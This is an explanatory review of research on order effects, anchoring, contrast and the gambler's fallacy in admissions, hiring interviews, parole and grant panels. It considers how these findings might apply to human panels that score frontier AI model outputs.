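# Order effects and anchoring in candidate screening, and whether AI-assisted review can counteract them in frontier model evaluation panels

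## Judging in sequence: the basic ideas and the two settings

People who assess many things one after another, such as job applications or exam answers, tend to let the sequence affect their scores. An order effect is any change in a judgement that comes from an item's place in the sequence or from the items around it. Psychologists have studied order effects at length in simple tasks, such as judging the loudness of tones, and have since found them in admissions, hiring, teaching and sport. Several research groups have built software to counteract these effects. People who evaluate the most capable AI models also score long series of items, so order effects could bias their scores too, and the same remedies might help.

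Suppose two university reviewers read the same borderline application, Reviewer A after three weak files and Reviewer B after three strong ones. If independent readers would give the file 5 out of 10, A might give it a 6 and B a 4. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) introduces the problem with a similar scenario, in which a borderline applicant may be admitted after a run of unqualified applicants but rejected after a run of qualified ones.

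That pattern is a contrast effect, in which an item seems worse after a strong item and better after a weak one. In an assimilation effect, the score moves towards the previous item's score. Reviewer A, who has been handing out 2s and 3s, would then give the borderline file a 4, and B would give it a 6. Anchoring occurs when an earlier value or impression, even an irrelevant one, pulls a judgement towards it. If that earlier value is the previous file's score, anchoring and assimilation would both move the next score towards it.

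Position bias and calibration drift depend more on an item's place than on its neighbours. Position bias is an advantage or penalty that an item gets from its place in a list or pair, regardless of its quality. In *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*, an article in The Conversation, the psychologist Robin Kramer writes that people remember the first and last items in a sequence best and also judge them more favourably in competitions. Calibration drift is a gradual change in how a reviewer uses the scoring scale over the course of a review. For *BiasEye*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven experienced admissions reviewers and were told that early applicants tend to get low scores because reviewers are cautious until they know the applicant pool. However, one reviewer described going back to lower high early scores after seeing more competitive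 applicants. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements of drift, and they differ on whether early scores are too low or too high.

For the borderline file, which both reviewers read in fourth place, the predictions are as follows.

| Effect | Reviewer A, after three weak files | Reviewer B, after three strong files |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast effect | Higher score | Lower score |
| Assimilation effect | Lower score | Higher score |
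| Anchoring on the previous score | Lower score | Higher score |
| Position bias | Same shift as B | Same shift as A |
| Calibration drift | Same shift as B, if both drift alike | Same shift as A, if both drift alike |

Contrast and assimilation can also occur together, because the reviewer carries forward both the previous item and the score it received. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, asked 25 university staff and students to estimate the prices of 100 chairs, in a random order for each person. For each participant they then fitted the equation

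Jₙ = γ + α₀Pₙ + α₁Pₙ₋₁ + β₁Jₙ₋₁ + ε

where Jₙ is the current estimate, Pₙ is the true price of the current chair, and Pₙ₋₁ and Jₙ₋₁ are the true price and the estimate for the chair before it. With all values in logarithms, the average coefficient was 0.163 on the previous estimate and −0.034 on the previous true price. Other things equal, a previous estimate twice as high went with a current estimate about 12% higher, while a previous chair twice as expensive went with a current estimate about 2% lower. Participants assimilated to their own last answer and contrasted with the last chair. Both effects were small beside that of the chair in front of them: the previous trial accounted for about 4% of the variation in estimates, against 49% for the current chair's price. Since the two pulls partly cancel, a study that looks only at the net change can understate both.

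It is hard to predict whether contrast or assimilation will dominate. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004), a dissertation on exam grading, reviews experiments in which Murphy and colleagues showed raters three videotaped lectures by the same lecturer. Raters scored an average lecture higher after two poor lectures than after two good ones, a contrast effect. When the average lecture came first and raters scored it only after watching all three, their ratings showed assimilation instead. Sumer and Knight found contrast when participants had to rate a secretary's earlier performance, and assimilation when they read about it without rating it. Haar favors the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's explanation that looking for similarities between two performances produces assimilation, while looking for differences produces contrast. Haar's own grading experiments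 broadly supported this explanation, and assimilation was the stronger effect overall.

### What "anchoring" refers to

In this literature, "anchoring" can mean the effect of a number that people see beforehand, of a first impression of the same candidate, or of a reviewer's own recent decisions. These three meanings do not all imply the same change in the score.

The classic account of numerical anchoring is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which described adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that are generally useful but lead to systematic errors. In their best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023),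 a randomised trial with reviewers of scientific papers, gives the usual explanation that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. That value can be irrelevant, like the wheel's number, or come from a person's own partial calculation. On this explanation, a colleague's score at the top of a file could anchor the next reviewer.

Impressions can anchor judgments, as numbers can. In the halo effect, a good opinion of one trait influences a judge's opinion of the others, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a form of anchoring. In their example, a perfect mathematics grade leads a reviewer to expect equally exceptional performance elsewhere. One of their interviewees felt inclined to give an outstanding applicant extra points on every criterion. The effect can also be negative. Another interviewee wondered whether an applicant's parents had written the self-introduction, and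 began to doubt the applicant's other achievements. Because the halo effect operates within a single file, shuffling the files will not remove it.

Echterhoff and colleagues use "anchoring" for the influence of a reviewer's own recent decisions on the next one. In their scenario, the borderline applicant benefits from earlier rejections, so the new decision moves away from the old ones. In their everyday example, a $100 T-shirt likewise seems cheap after a $1,000 one. Both are contrast effects as Yeates, Byrne and Eva use the term in their work on how clinicians assess first-year doctors, where scores shift away from the standard of preceding performances. Calling these effects "anchoring" is confusing because anchoring in the classic sense would move the new decision toward the earlier ones.

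The label also affects which remedy to choose. Hiding earlier scores may weaken a numerical anchor, but it does little to reduce contrast with a file that the reviewer still remembers. These influences can also act together. Liu and colleagues point out that an anchor from the earliest applications and a bias from the most recent ones may push the next decision in the same or opposite directions.

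### Candidate screening and frontier model evaluation

In candidate screening, a few reviewers and a committee assess many files. The reviewers whom Liu and colleagues interviewed described several rounds in which junior reviewers, some of them senior students, remove the weaker applications and professors read the more competitive ones. The admissions committee distributes and orders the files at random. In each round, at least three reviewers score each applicant on separate criteria, such as academic record and activities outside class, and the committee uses the average. Averaging reduces errors that differ between reviewers, but not an error they share, as could happen if all three read the files in the same order. Reviewers have one or two weeks and fit the work around other duties, sometimes reading a few files a day and sometimes working in one long block. They also receive a suggested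 mean score to aim for, so giving early applicants high scores leaves less room for high scores later, even if the reviewer's perception is unbiased. Final admissions are decided through interviews and committee meetings. BiasEye is meant for the scoring stage. It is a bias-aware interface, which is review software that shows reviewers information meant to reveal or reduce inconsistency in their own scores. It relies on a preference model, a statistical model that predicts a reviewer's scores from their past ones.

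Frontier model evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models. Graders, the people who score the material, may choose the better of two answers, mark a single answer against written criteria, or read the transcript of a long task and judge how the model behaved. Sometimes another AI model does the scoring, as an automated grader. Specialists may also weigh evidence about dangerous capabilities, such as the results of an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Here, "evaluation panel" means any arrangement in which two or more people score a model's outputs, transcripts or risk evidence and someone combines their judgements. Such panels resemble admissions in that a few people apply a common scale to a series of items, and a decision follows. The idea that order effects arise on these panels is so far an inference from this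 resemblance, since the experiments described above had people judge lectures, exam performances and chairs.

### When a difference in scores is a bias

In both settings the true quality of an item is usually unknown. Classical test theory, which Haar takes as a starting point, treats every observed score as a true value plus an error. For a reviewer who works through a sequence, the error has several parts:

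observed score = true quality + reviewer's leniency + order effect + chance error

A researcher sees only the left-hand side. An admissions office that already knew how good its applicants were would not need reviewers, and later performance can show this only after years, and only for the applicants who got in. Some model outputs can be checked directly, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as when deciding whether medical advice was sound or whether a set of test results amounts to a serious risk.

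This makes the gap between Reviewer A and Reviewer B hard to interpret. B's lower score fits a contrast effect, but B may just be a harsher marker. Haar cites a study of oral examinations in a medical specialty, with 60 raters and more than 350 candidates, in which lenient or severe rating styles significantly biased a quarter of the ratings. File order can also mislead. If the files are grouped by school, strong applicants may appear together, and high scores will follow high scores without any assimilation. Similarly, gymnastics teams usually place their better athletes last, so later gymnasts may deserve higher scores, and judges who know the custom also expect more of them.

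When reviewers read files in random order, the files that follow strong ones are, on average over many sequences, as good as those that follow weak ones. If their scores still differ systematically, and the files were also randomly assigned to reviewers, the order is the likely cause.

It may still be unclear how the sequence affected the decisions. Researchers often measure autocorrelation, the correlation between successive decisions by the same reviewer. A negative value, meaning that acceptances tend to follow rejections, is consistent with both a contrast effect and the gambler's fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the fallacy with roulette, where most people believe that black is due after a long run of red. Similarly, a reviewer who has accepted three applicants in a row may feel that a rejection is due before opening the fourth file. A quota or a target mean can produce the same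 alternation.

A study also needs a reference judgement, an independent assessment that stands in for the unknown true quality. Researchers can use it to classify the previous file as strong or weak without relying on the reviewer under study, and to see how far the reviewer's current score departs from other assessments of the same file. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, used the ratings of two other evaluators for this purpose in their analysis of German admission and hiring interviews. Such ratings are still human opinions with order effects of their own. They are most useful when the other evaluators saw the candidate in a different sequence, so that their errors are unlikely to match the reviewer's.

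Experimenters can avoid part of the difficulty by holding the item constant. The University of British Columbia's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes an experiment in which physicians graded videos of young doctors who followed scripts for good, poor and borderline performances. If experimenters randomly assign physicians to see either good or poor performances first, and both groups then score the same borderline videos, a reliable difference between the groups' scores is an order effect, whatever the videos' true quality. Experimenters still need a reference judgement to decide which group scored more accurately.

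## Evidence from real interviews and selection decisions

Experimenters can show two groups of judges the same scripted videos in different orders, but they can't do this with real job interviews. Evidence from real selection therefore has to come from records in which the order of candidates was random or nearly so. Radbruch and Schiprowski analysed two such sets of records from Germany in a paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

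### Two German selection processes

The larger dataset contains 29,466 interview ratings of applicants for a government-funded study grant. The applicants were first-year university students from the top 2.5% of their school's graduating class, and about 48 of them attended each two-day workshop. Every applicant had two one-to-one interviews and led a group discussion, and a different evaluator rated each of the three. Each evaluator, usually a former grant holder, conducted 12 interviews, six a day, and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a yes vote. Applicants needed two yes votes and 23 points in total.

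The other set covers 8,423 interviews at a large consulting company. Candidates for jobs and internships usually had three interviews in a day, and each consultant usually saw three candidates. The consultants, all trained interviewers, rated candidates on a three-point scale on which 3 meant "hire". A committee then made the decision without a fixed cut-off score. Neither organisation set a quota for a single workshop or interview day.

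The order was quasi-random, meaning that nobody drew lots for each slot but the procedure had no link to the candidates' quality. The grant programme numbered applicants and evaluators and matched them using a fixed timetable. At the company, the personnel department assigned the slots. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign that strong candidates tended to follow either strong or weak ones.

The study's reference judgement was the average rating from the other two evaluators, who each saw the candidates in a different order. This measure is noisy, with a correlation with the remaining evaluator's rating of 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 at the company. School grades were a worse measure, partly because both organisations had already used them to select candidates.

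The main regression estimates how a candidate's rating changes when another candidate in the same evaluator's sequence is better. It holds constant the candidate's own quality, the average quality of the remaining candidates, the recorded traits of candidate and evaluator, the interview slot and the workshop. Radbruch and Schiprowski ran it separately for each distance between the two candidates, from eleven places before to eleven places after. Because the company's sequences were short, they went only two places in each direction there and left out the average quality of the remaining candidates. If evaluators judged each candidate independently of the others, all the estimates would be close to zero.

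### How much the previous candidate matters

Almost all the estimates for the grant were negative, so applicants did worse when the other applicants were strong. The applicant immediately before had about three times as much influence as the average other applicant.

| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the candidate's own quality is 1 SD higher | +0.35 SD | +0.23 SD |
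| Change in rating when the previous candidate's quality is 1 SD higher | −0.09 SD | −0.12 SD |
| Share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes after a yes | −6 points | −13 points |
| Share of candidates admitted or hired | 25% | 29% |
| Change in that share for one more yes vote among the two previous candidates | −4 points | −6 to −7 points |

(SD stands for standard deviation, and "points" for percentage points.)

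On the grant's ten-point scale, 0.09 standard deviations is about a sixth of a point. This is a quarter of the effect of the applicant's own measured quality, and at the company the proportion is about half. Noise in the quality measure shrinks both estimates. When Radbruch and Schiprowski corrected for it by using one of the other ratings to predict the second, both grant estimates roughly tripled, but the ratio between them stayed at a little over a quarter. The ratio is therefore a better guide to the size of the bias than either estimate alone.

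Later applicants also affected the ratings of earlier ones. This fits the grant programme's instructions, under which evaluators settle their ratings only after the last interview. Many write down provisional ratings and then adjust them. Much of the previous applicant's influence remained even though evaluators had this chance to correct it.

The votes show the same pattern. Lenient evaluators say yes often, so one yes tends to follow another. To account for this, Radbruch and Schiprowski also controlled for each evaluator's other decisions. After a yes vote, the next candidate's chance of a yes was about 15% lower than average for the grant and 40% lower at the company. The drop for the grant is about the same as the effect of drawing an evaluator who is one standard deviation less lenient, and the drop at the company is equivalent to two standard deviations.

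How many votes does this change? Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, give a formula for the share of decisions that the sequence reverses:

share reversed = −2β × a × (1 − a)

Here β is the change in the chance of a yes after a yes, and a is the overall share of yes decisions. At the company, β is −0.131 and a is 0.31. A candidate's chance of a yes rises by about 4 percentage points after a no and falls by about 9 after a yes. Weighted by how often each happens, these shifts reverse 5.6% of recommendations. The same calculation gives 2.7% for the grant. The formula assumes that the bias doesn't change the overall share of yes votes. Reversals affect strong candidates more, reaching up to 10% of recommendations for the better half at the company, because the weakest would mostly get a no whoever came before them.

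Averaging over evaluators did not remove the order effect. Each candidate had two interviews that could follow another candidate's, and one more yes vote for those two predecessors cut the chance of admission or a job offer by about a fifth. With so few ratings per candidate, a yes vote for one predecessor can still decide the outcome.

### What weakens the effect and what does not

The effect was strongest at the start of a sequence. In the second and third grant interviews, a yes for the previous applicant lowered the next applicant's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points. In the last three interviews, the effect was about 3 points. At the company, the effect fell from 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third. The company's average effect seems to be higher mainly because its sequences were short, since the effect was similar in the first few grant interviews.

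The effect was also weaker when interviews were further apart. It was about half as large when at least an hour separated two grant interviews, and it nearly disappeared overnight. Many of the longer gaps included a group discussion that the evaluator had to assess, so this is not clear evidence that rest reduces the effect. At the company, the last candidate of one interview day had no detectable influence on the assessment of the first candidate of the next.

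The effect was stronger when successive applicants were similar. Radbruch and Schiprowski compared grant applicants on gender, field of study, migration background and whether they were the first in their family to attend university. The effect was about 8 percentage points when the current applicant shared more of these traits with the previous applicant than with the one before that, and about 2 points when the applicant two places earlier was the closer match.

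The effect did not vary with experience. It was the same for evaluators at their first workshop as for those who had attended three or more, and the same for consultants with no earlier interview days as for those with twelve or more. Age and an additional two-day training course did not help in the grant programme, and managerial responsibility did not help at the company. Choosing more senior interviewers would therefore not have solved the problem. The two economists also examined four remedies, including a short briefing for evaluators, which produced no detectable improvement.

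### A model of remembered candidates

To explain these patterns, Radbruch and Schiprowski adapt a model by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. An evaluator compares the candidate with a norm, which consists of the earlier candidates who come to mind:

V = q + σ(q − norm)

V is the evaluator's valuation, q is the candidate's quality as the evaluator perceives it, and σ is the weight on the comparison. The norm is a weighted average of the earlier candidates' perceived quality:

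norm = ω₁q₁ + ω₂q₂ + ω₃q₃ + …

where q₁ belongs to the previous candidate, q₂ to the one before, and so on. Each weight ω is that interview's similarity to the current one, divided by the summed similarity of all the earlier interviews. Similarity covers closeness in time as well as shared traits. The weights always add up to 1, so a candidate who comes to mind more easily crowds out the others.

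Suppose σ is 0.2, the previous candidate has half the weight in the norm, and the older candidates average 6. If the current candidate's quality is 6 and the previous candidate was a 9, the norm is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, and the current candidate's valuation is 6 + 0.2 × (6 − 7.5) = 5.7, which is 0.3 points below their quality. If the previous candidate was a 3, the norm is 4.5 and the valuation is 6.3, which is 0.3 points above their quality.

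In the full model, σ is zero when the candidate matches the norm and grows with the difference, up to a limit, because large differences attract more attention. In the data, too, most of the previous candidate's influence came from pairs that differed widely in quality. The estimated weight on the previous candidate is above one half, at 72% for a fourth grant interview and 82% for a third company interview. Using 72% in the example would widen the gap between the two valuations from 0.6 points to almost 0.9.

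Radbruch and Schiprowski's findings on grant interviews suggest that newer interviews crowd out memories of earlier ones. Among interviews that had ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier, those with no other interview in between had a clearly stronger influence than those with one. If memories only faded with time, interviews that ended equally long ago should have equal influence. They cite a similar finding that people's memory of where they had parked held up over time unless they had parked again since.

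The model explains less well why the effect declines over the sequence. The economists attribute the decline to the growing number of remembered candidates, which dilutes the weight of the previous one. But under their main estimates for the grant, that weight falls from 100% in the second interview to 72% in the fourth, and then only to 70% in the twelfth. That drop is far too small to reduce the effect from 10 percentage points to 3. Something else, such as a steadier sense of the standard, probably also weakens the effect later in the sequence.

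They also tried a version in which the norm pulls ratings towards itself, as anchoring would. It fitted the grant data somewhat worse because it predicts slight assimilation between candidates of similar quality, which does not appear in the data. Contrast appears to dominate in these interviews.

### Learning the standard

An evaluator might also learn from a good candidate that the field is strong and the standard should be higher. That would be a sensible inference for someone new to the task, and it would lower the next rating just as a contrast effect does.

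However, an evaluator who learns in the ordinary statistical way would give equal weight to all the candidates seen so far, so the previous one would have no extra influence. Learning should also matter less to experienced evaluators, who already know the standard, and more when the evidence about the previous candidate is clear. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested the last prediction by separating previous candidates on whom the other two evaluators agreed from those on whom they disagreed, and found that the effect was no stronger when they agreed. An evaluator who learns but quickly forgets could still produce part of the pattern. Learning more easily explains the weaker influence of the sequence as a whole, including the candidates who came later.

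### The gambler's fallacy

Chen and colleagues found negative autocorrelation in the decisions of American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. The explanation they favour is the gambler's fallacy, in which a weak candidate seems due after a strong one.

Their asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally took them in order of filing. A judge was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. But many judges granted or refused nearly all applications from certain countries, so their previous decision could have little effect. The difference was 3.3 points when the analysis excluded these judges and covered only consecutive cases of the same legal type on the same day. It was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality as when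 they did not. Nobody knows which decisions were right, so the figures show inconsistency but cannot identify the mistakes.

Chen and colleagues analyzed data from an experiment in which other researchers had asked loan officers to review six real loan applications per session, in random order. The outcome of every loan was on record. The decisions affected no borrower, the officers had no quota, and their banks would learn their accuracy but not the order of their decisions. The officers also knew that the applications came from a large pool, so one good application gave them almost no information about the next. Officers who earned a fixed sum for every approval, whatever the loan's quality, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the drop was 23 points. The results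 barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for the loan's actual quality, which means that the officers were making errors.

When loan officers' pay depended on telling good loans from bad ones, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, although officers with moderate approval rates still showed an effect of about 5 points. Officers who spent longer on a file also showed a smaller effect. Experience reduced the effect among judges, but not among the German interviewers. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may hold the same false expectation as novices but rely on it less, because they learn more from the case itself.

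"Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy" studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, comparing pitches in the same location. The effect more than doubled for close calls near the edge of the strike zone. In all three groups, this tendency to reverse the previous decision was strongest when the case was ambiguous or when the decision-maker had little reason to be careful.

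Decisions alone cannot easily separate the gambler's fallacy from a contrast effect. The fallacy comes before the evaluator sees the next case and contrast comes after, but both produce a no after a yes. Researchers have tried three ways of telling them apart:

- **Streaks.** Someone who commits the fallacy should find a third yes in a row even less likely than a second. After two grants in a row, asylum judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals. After a refusal and then a grant, they were 3.7 points less likely. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance. In the German data, a second earlier yes did not strengthen the effect of the latest one.
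- **Quality beyond the decision.** In the simplest version of the fallacy, only the previous yes or no matters. In a contrast effect, an outstanding candidate should do more damage than one who barely passed. Chen and colleagues found no influence of the previous case's measured quality once they knew the decision. Radbruch and Schiprowski did find one in both German processes.
- **Separate skills.** The company scored cognitive and non-cognitive skills separately. A previous candidate with strong cognitive skills lowered the next cognitive score by 0.096, while strong non-cognitive skills lowered it by only 0.035. An evaluator who merely expected a weaker candidate would have little reason to mark down one skill in particular. For the non-cognitive score the difference had the same direction but was not statistically significant.

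The German evidence leans towards contrast, and its measure of quality comes from people who met the same candidates. The evidence on judges and loan officers leans slightly the other way, but Chen and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out contrast effects. Contrast and expectation may well operate together, since someone who expects a weak candidate may then perceive the candidate as weak.

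### Daily quotas

Interviewers may also try to balance each day's results. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, call this narrow bracketing, in which people treat the few applicants they see in a day as a separate set and avoid giving that set scores that differ much from what they expect of the whole pool. An interviewer who has recommended three applicants before lunch may hesitate to recommend a fourth, even though hundreds more will come that year.

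Two researchers analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school. From the third interview of the day onwards, a one-point higher average for the day's earlier applicants was associated with a score about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale. To offset a typical increase in that average, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard business school test. The same pattern would arise if weaker applicants tended to follow stronger ones in the daily schedule, but the researchers found that applicants who followed a high-scoring group did not have lower test scores or less work experience.

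Simonsohn and Gino looked at five subscores, including communication and teamwork, to distinguish the effect of a daily quota from that of contrast between applicants. They reasoned that an interviewer would notice the contrast between an eloquent applicant and an inarticulate one, but would be unlikely to keep a daily quota for eloquence. None of the subscores showed a significant effect, which they took as evidence against contrast. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the estimate for the average of all five was −0.051, more than half of the −0.088 for the overall score in the fullest version of their analysis, and an effect of that size is hard to detect with 31 interviewers.

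The effect also grew as the day went on, which is what we would expect if interviewers worry about the day's total. In Germany, the influence of the previous candidate shrank instead. These results don't directly conflict, because Simonsohn and Gino measured the influence of the day's average without separating out the most recent applicant. Under a quota, a yes should have the same effect whether it came in the last interview or the one before. But the order mattered for the asylum judges. Compared with two refusals, a refusal followed by a grant lowered the chance of asylum in the next case, while a grant followed by a refusal left it about the same. A daily quota might therefore explain the influence of the whole group, while a contrast effect might explain the extra influence of the last person.

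The business school data also warrant caution. In 2023, after allegations of data fabrication in other papers by Gino, her co-authors began documenting the origin of their shared data in the Many Co-Authors project. Simonsohn reported there that the school's admissions office had supplied the files through Gino. As of September 2023, he had found no sign of tampering and did not plan to retract the article. The school had changed its computer system and could not confirm the records, but the German results do not depend on them.

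### The cost of going first

The first candidate reviewed cannot suffer by comparison with an earlier one. *Good to Go First?* (Bian, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) examines this position in a Beijing competition for grants to young technology companies. Software assigned each written proposal to five evaluators, who worked alone at computers and gave marks from 0 to 100. The same proposal could be the first for one evaluator and the twentieth for another, so comparing its marks across evaluators controls for quality. Because nobody presented in person, applicants' nerves cannot explain any order effect.

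*After you. No, really*, HKU Business School's summary of the research, describes data on 400 evaluators and 2,938 proposals from 2016 and 2017. Proposals evaluated first received marks more than 8% lower than later ones. According to the journal abstract, a company whose proposal came first needed total assets in the top tenth to match the evaluation of a later company with assets in the bottom tenth. That gap in assets is large partly because evaluators gave assets little weight.

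The researchers attribute this to calibration. In a selective competition, evaluators start with a high and rather abstract standard, avoid extreme marks, and relax once they know what the proposals are like. Evaluators with a background in venture capital, who were used to stronger companies, were especially hard on their first proposal. This agrees with what admissions reviewers told Liu and colleagues about early applicants getting low scores, but the evidence here comes from recorded marks rather than reviewers' recollections. If a proposal comes first for only one of its five evaluators, an 8% penalty lowers its total by about 1.6%. That can be enough to lose a grant when proposals are funded in rank order until the budget runs out.

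### When the order is not random

*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that rulings in Israeli parole hearings depended heavily on the order of cases. Judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges until they prefer the easy option of leaving a prisoner where he is. Chen and colleagues controlled for the time of day in their asylum analysis because of this possibility.

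In *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the hearings was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any time of day, usually came last within each session. If a board released half of the prisoners with lawyers and a tenth of those without, and heard the two groups in that order, its parole rate would drop from 50% to 10% even if no judge got tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

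Andreas Glöckner's simulations in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016) showed that the way judges schedule cases could also produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the end of the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Fatigue may still play some role, but we cannot tell from the hearings how large it is.

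The same doubt applies to any pile of applications that someone has sorted, whether by date of arrival or by a first impression of quality. Controlling for recorded information helps only if the records include whatever determined the order. Chen and colleagues showed that the recorded signs of a strong asylum case did not alternate from one case to the next, but they had to assume that anything missing from the court records did not alternate either.

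## Controlled experiments on anchors and order

Experimenters decide what people see first, so they know how the order came about. Most anchoring experiments follow the two steps of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimates of two groups that saw different numbers were 20 percentage points apart, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

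People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers, which gives a higher result when the large numbers come first, and then adjusted too little. A reviewer who forms a provisional score from the first page of a file may likewise adjust it too little after reading the rest.

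### Two explanations of anchoring

According to the insufficient adjustment account, people stop moving away from the anchor as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks a river is between 2,000 and 4,000 km long will stop near 4,000 after a high anchor and near 2,000 after a low one.

This account does not easily explain anchors that are plausible from the start. In an experiment by Northcraft and Neale, suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although participants had no obvious reason to adjust away from any of them. In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that comparing something with the anchor causes the bias. To decide whether it is above or below the anchor, people consider whether it might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts that fit. Those facts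 are still easy to recall when they make their own estimate. If they are right, a reviewer who asks whether an applicant deserves a 9 thinks mainly of the applicant's strengths and then gives a score with those strengths in mind.

If so, an anchor should lose its effect when the facts it brings to mind have little to do with the next question. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students and two German landmarks. Some students, for example, considered whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. When students then estimated the same dimension, answers after the high anchor were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low anchor. When they estimated a different dimension, such as the gate's width, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. The number alone therefore cannot explain the effect. These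 figures are rough because each group had only eight students, and a supporter of the adjustment account could reply that nobody uses a height as the starting point for estimating a width.

In another experiment, Strack and Mussweiler found a contrast effect when the two questions concerned different enough objects. This may help explain why anchoring and contrast can both occur in screening. A judgement may shift towards an earlier score for the same applicant but away from the memory of a different applicant.

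If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should stay closer to it. The recall account does not require this. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, running four experiments with 898 people and publishing their plans in advance. In one experiment, people with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for those without a limit, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. Across all four, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers reject the current version of the adjustment account but still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation. They concede that adjustment might happen over a much shorter or longer time than they tested.

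The evidence for the recall account is also mixed. The account predicts that comparing a quantity with an anchor should add nothing if making the estimate already brings the same facts to mind, and the results in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) fit that prediction. But in a later test, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example, and the examples did not match the anchor as the account predicts. Röseler and colleagues consider the recall account refuted. Psychologists can therefore produce anchoring much more reliably than they can explain it, so a remedy that depends on one particular mechanism rests on weak evidence.

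### Which anchors work reliably

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. Participants estimated four quantities, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, after seeing a number for each that was clearly too high or too low.

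The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements and puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. It remains large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. However, about 94% of the variation between the measurements reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular setting.

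Anchoring is most reliable when people compare the anchor with the quantity they are about to estimate. It is weaker or absent when the anchor belongs to a different dimension, when it is a random number, or when people merely come across it. A suggested score for the applicant under review is much closer to the reliable kind of anchor than the wheel of fortune's openly random numbers are, because it uses the same scale and the reviewer has to decide whether to agree with it.

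An incidental anchor is a number that people merely come across. In a well-known example, people would supposedly pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. According to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a large replication of one such experiment found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, against 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues, in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* (2020), also found no clear incidental anchoring, although the standard two-step procedure clearly produced anchoring in the same project. Their results suggest that people must think explicitly about an anchor for it to affect their estimates.

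If that is right, a number elsewhere on the screen should matter little. The previous item's score is harder to classify, because the reviewer has just produced it but does not have to compare it with the next item. The blog Replication Index discusses an analysis of 1,477 classic car sales at auction, in which a higher price for one car went with a higher price for the next, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. This resembles the assimilation that Matthews and Stewart found with chairs, but it could also arise if auctioneers placed similar cars together.

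Expertise does not reliably protect people from anchors. The book chapter *Anchoring effect* describes research by Englich and Mussweiler in which a prosecutor's sentencing demand swayed trial judges who had, on average, over 15 years of experience. Organisations also cannot easily identify who is most at risk. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that existing methods cannot reliably measure a person's susceptibility.

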